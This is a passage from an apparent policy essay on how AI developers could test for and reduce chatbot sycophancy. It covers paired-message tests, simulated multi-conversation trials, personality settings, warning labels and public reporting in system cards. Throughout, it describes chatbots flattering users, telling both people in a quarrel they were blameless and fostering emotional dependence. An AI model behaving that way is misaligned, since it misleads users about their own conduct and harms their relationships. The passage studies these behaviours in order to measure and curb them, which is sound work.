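Developers could also reduce the risks without changing their specifications, most usefully by testing models before release. Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that measure how well models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI tests separately for sycophancy, but the main set could easily miss an influence that the Model Spec doesn't mention, which is one reason to include a provision on users' identity.

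Developers could repeat Klem and Peters' check of whether a model finds both people in a quarrel blameless. Another test would give the model the same message from Daniel and from Leila, then reveal that he had lied about the rent and that her partner had taken her phone. The model should answer them alike until those facts emerge and differently afterwards. Testers could also simulate a user over 20 conversations and count how often the chatbot repeats a label from the first. They would need to test the complete product, with its memory switched on, because the Model Spec covers only the model.

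Slow changes in real users are harder to catch before release. A six-month trial would end long after the developer had adjusted the model's personality again. Denton and colleagues add that a change in someone's life is difficult to trace to a particular behaviour of the model, because so much else happens in the meantime. Developers could run such trials continuously and use the results to design shorter tests for future models.

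Letting users choose a chatbot's personality would give them some control over its style. ChatGPT users can already select a base style and adjust its warmth. This could reduce any tendency for users to drift toward the same default. It would do little to stop chatbots from wrongly clearing users of blame, since warm and neutral replies had about the same effect on people in the experiments on quarrels. Many people would probably choose the more flattering option, as participants in other experiments did. The October 2025 Model Spec does limit personalisation by not letting it override any rule above the lowest level of authority.

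Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* reports that teenagers, too, can make the chatbot friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic, although OpenAI's rules forbid it from encouraging emotional dependence. OpenAI could randomly assign the initial setting to test whether a warmer chatbot makes dependence more likely.

Disclosure to users looks less promising, since warning labels didn't clearly reduce the influence of sycophantic advice. A more specific statement, such as "You haven't told me how your sister reacted," might work better because it gives Marcus something to think about in his own case. No study has yet compared such statements with general labels.

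Developers could also disclose more to the public. Askell and colleagues promise that Anthropic will report where Claude falls short of its intentions, for example in system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. These reports could include how often a new model tells both people in the same quarrel that they were not at fault, how often it disagrees with users who blame themselves without good reason, and how often it judges someone's character when asked about a single action. Outside researchers could repeat the tests, and the results would benefit users' friends and family even if the users never read them.
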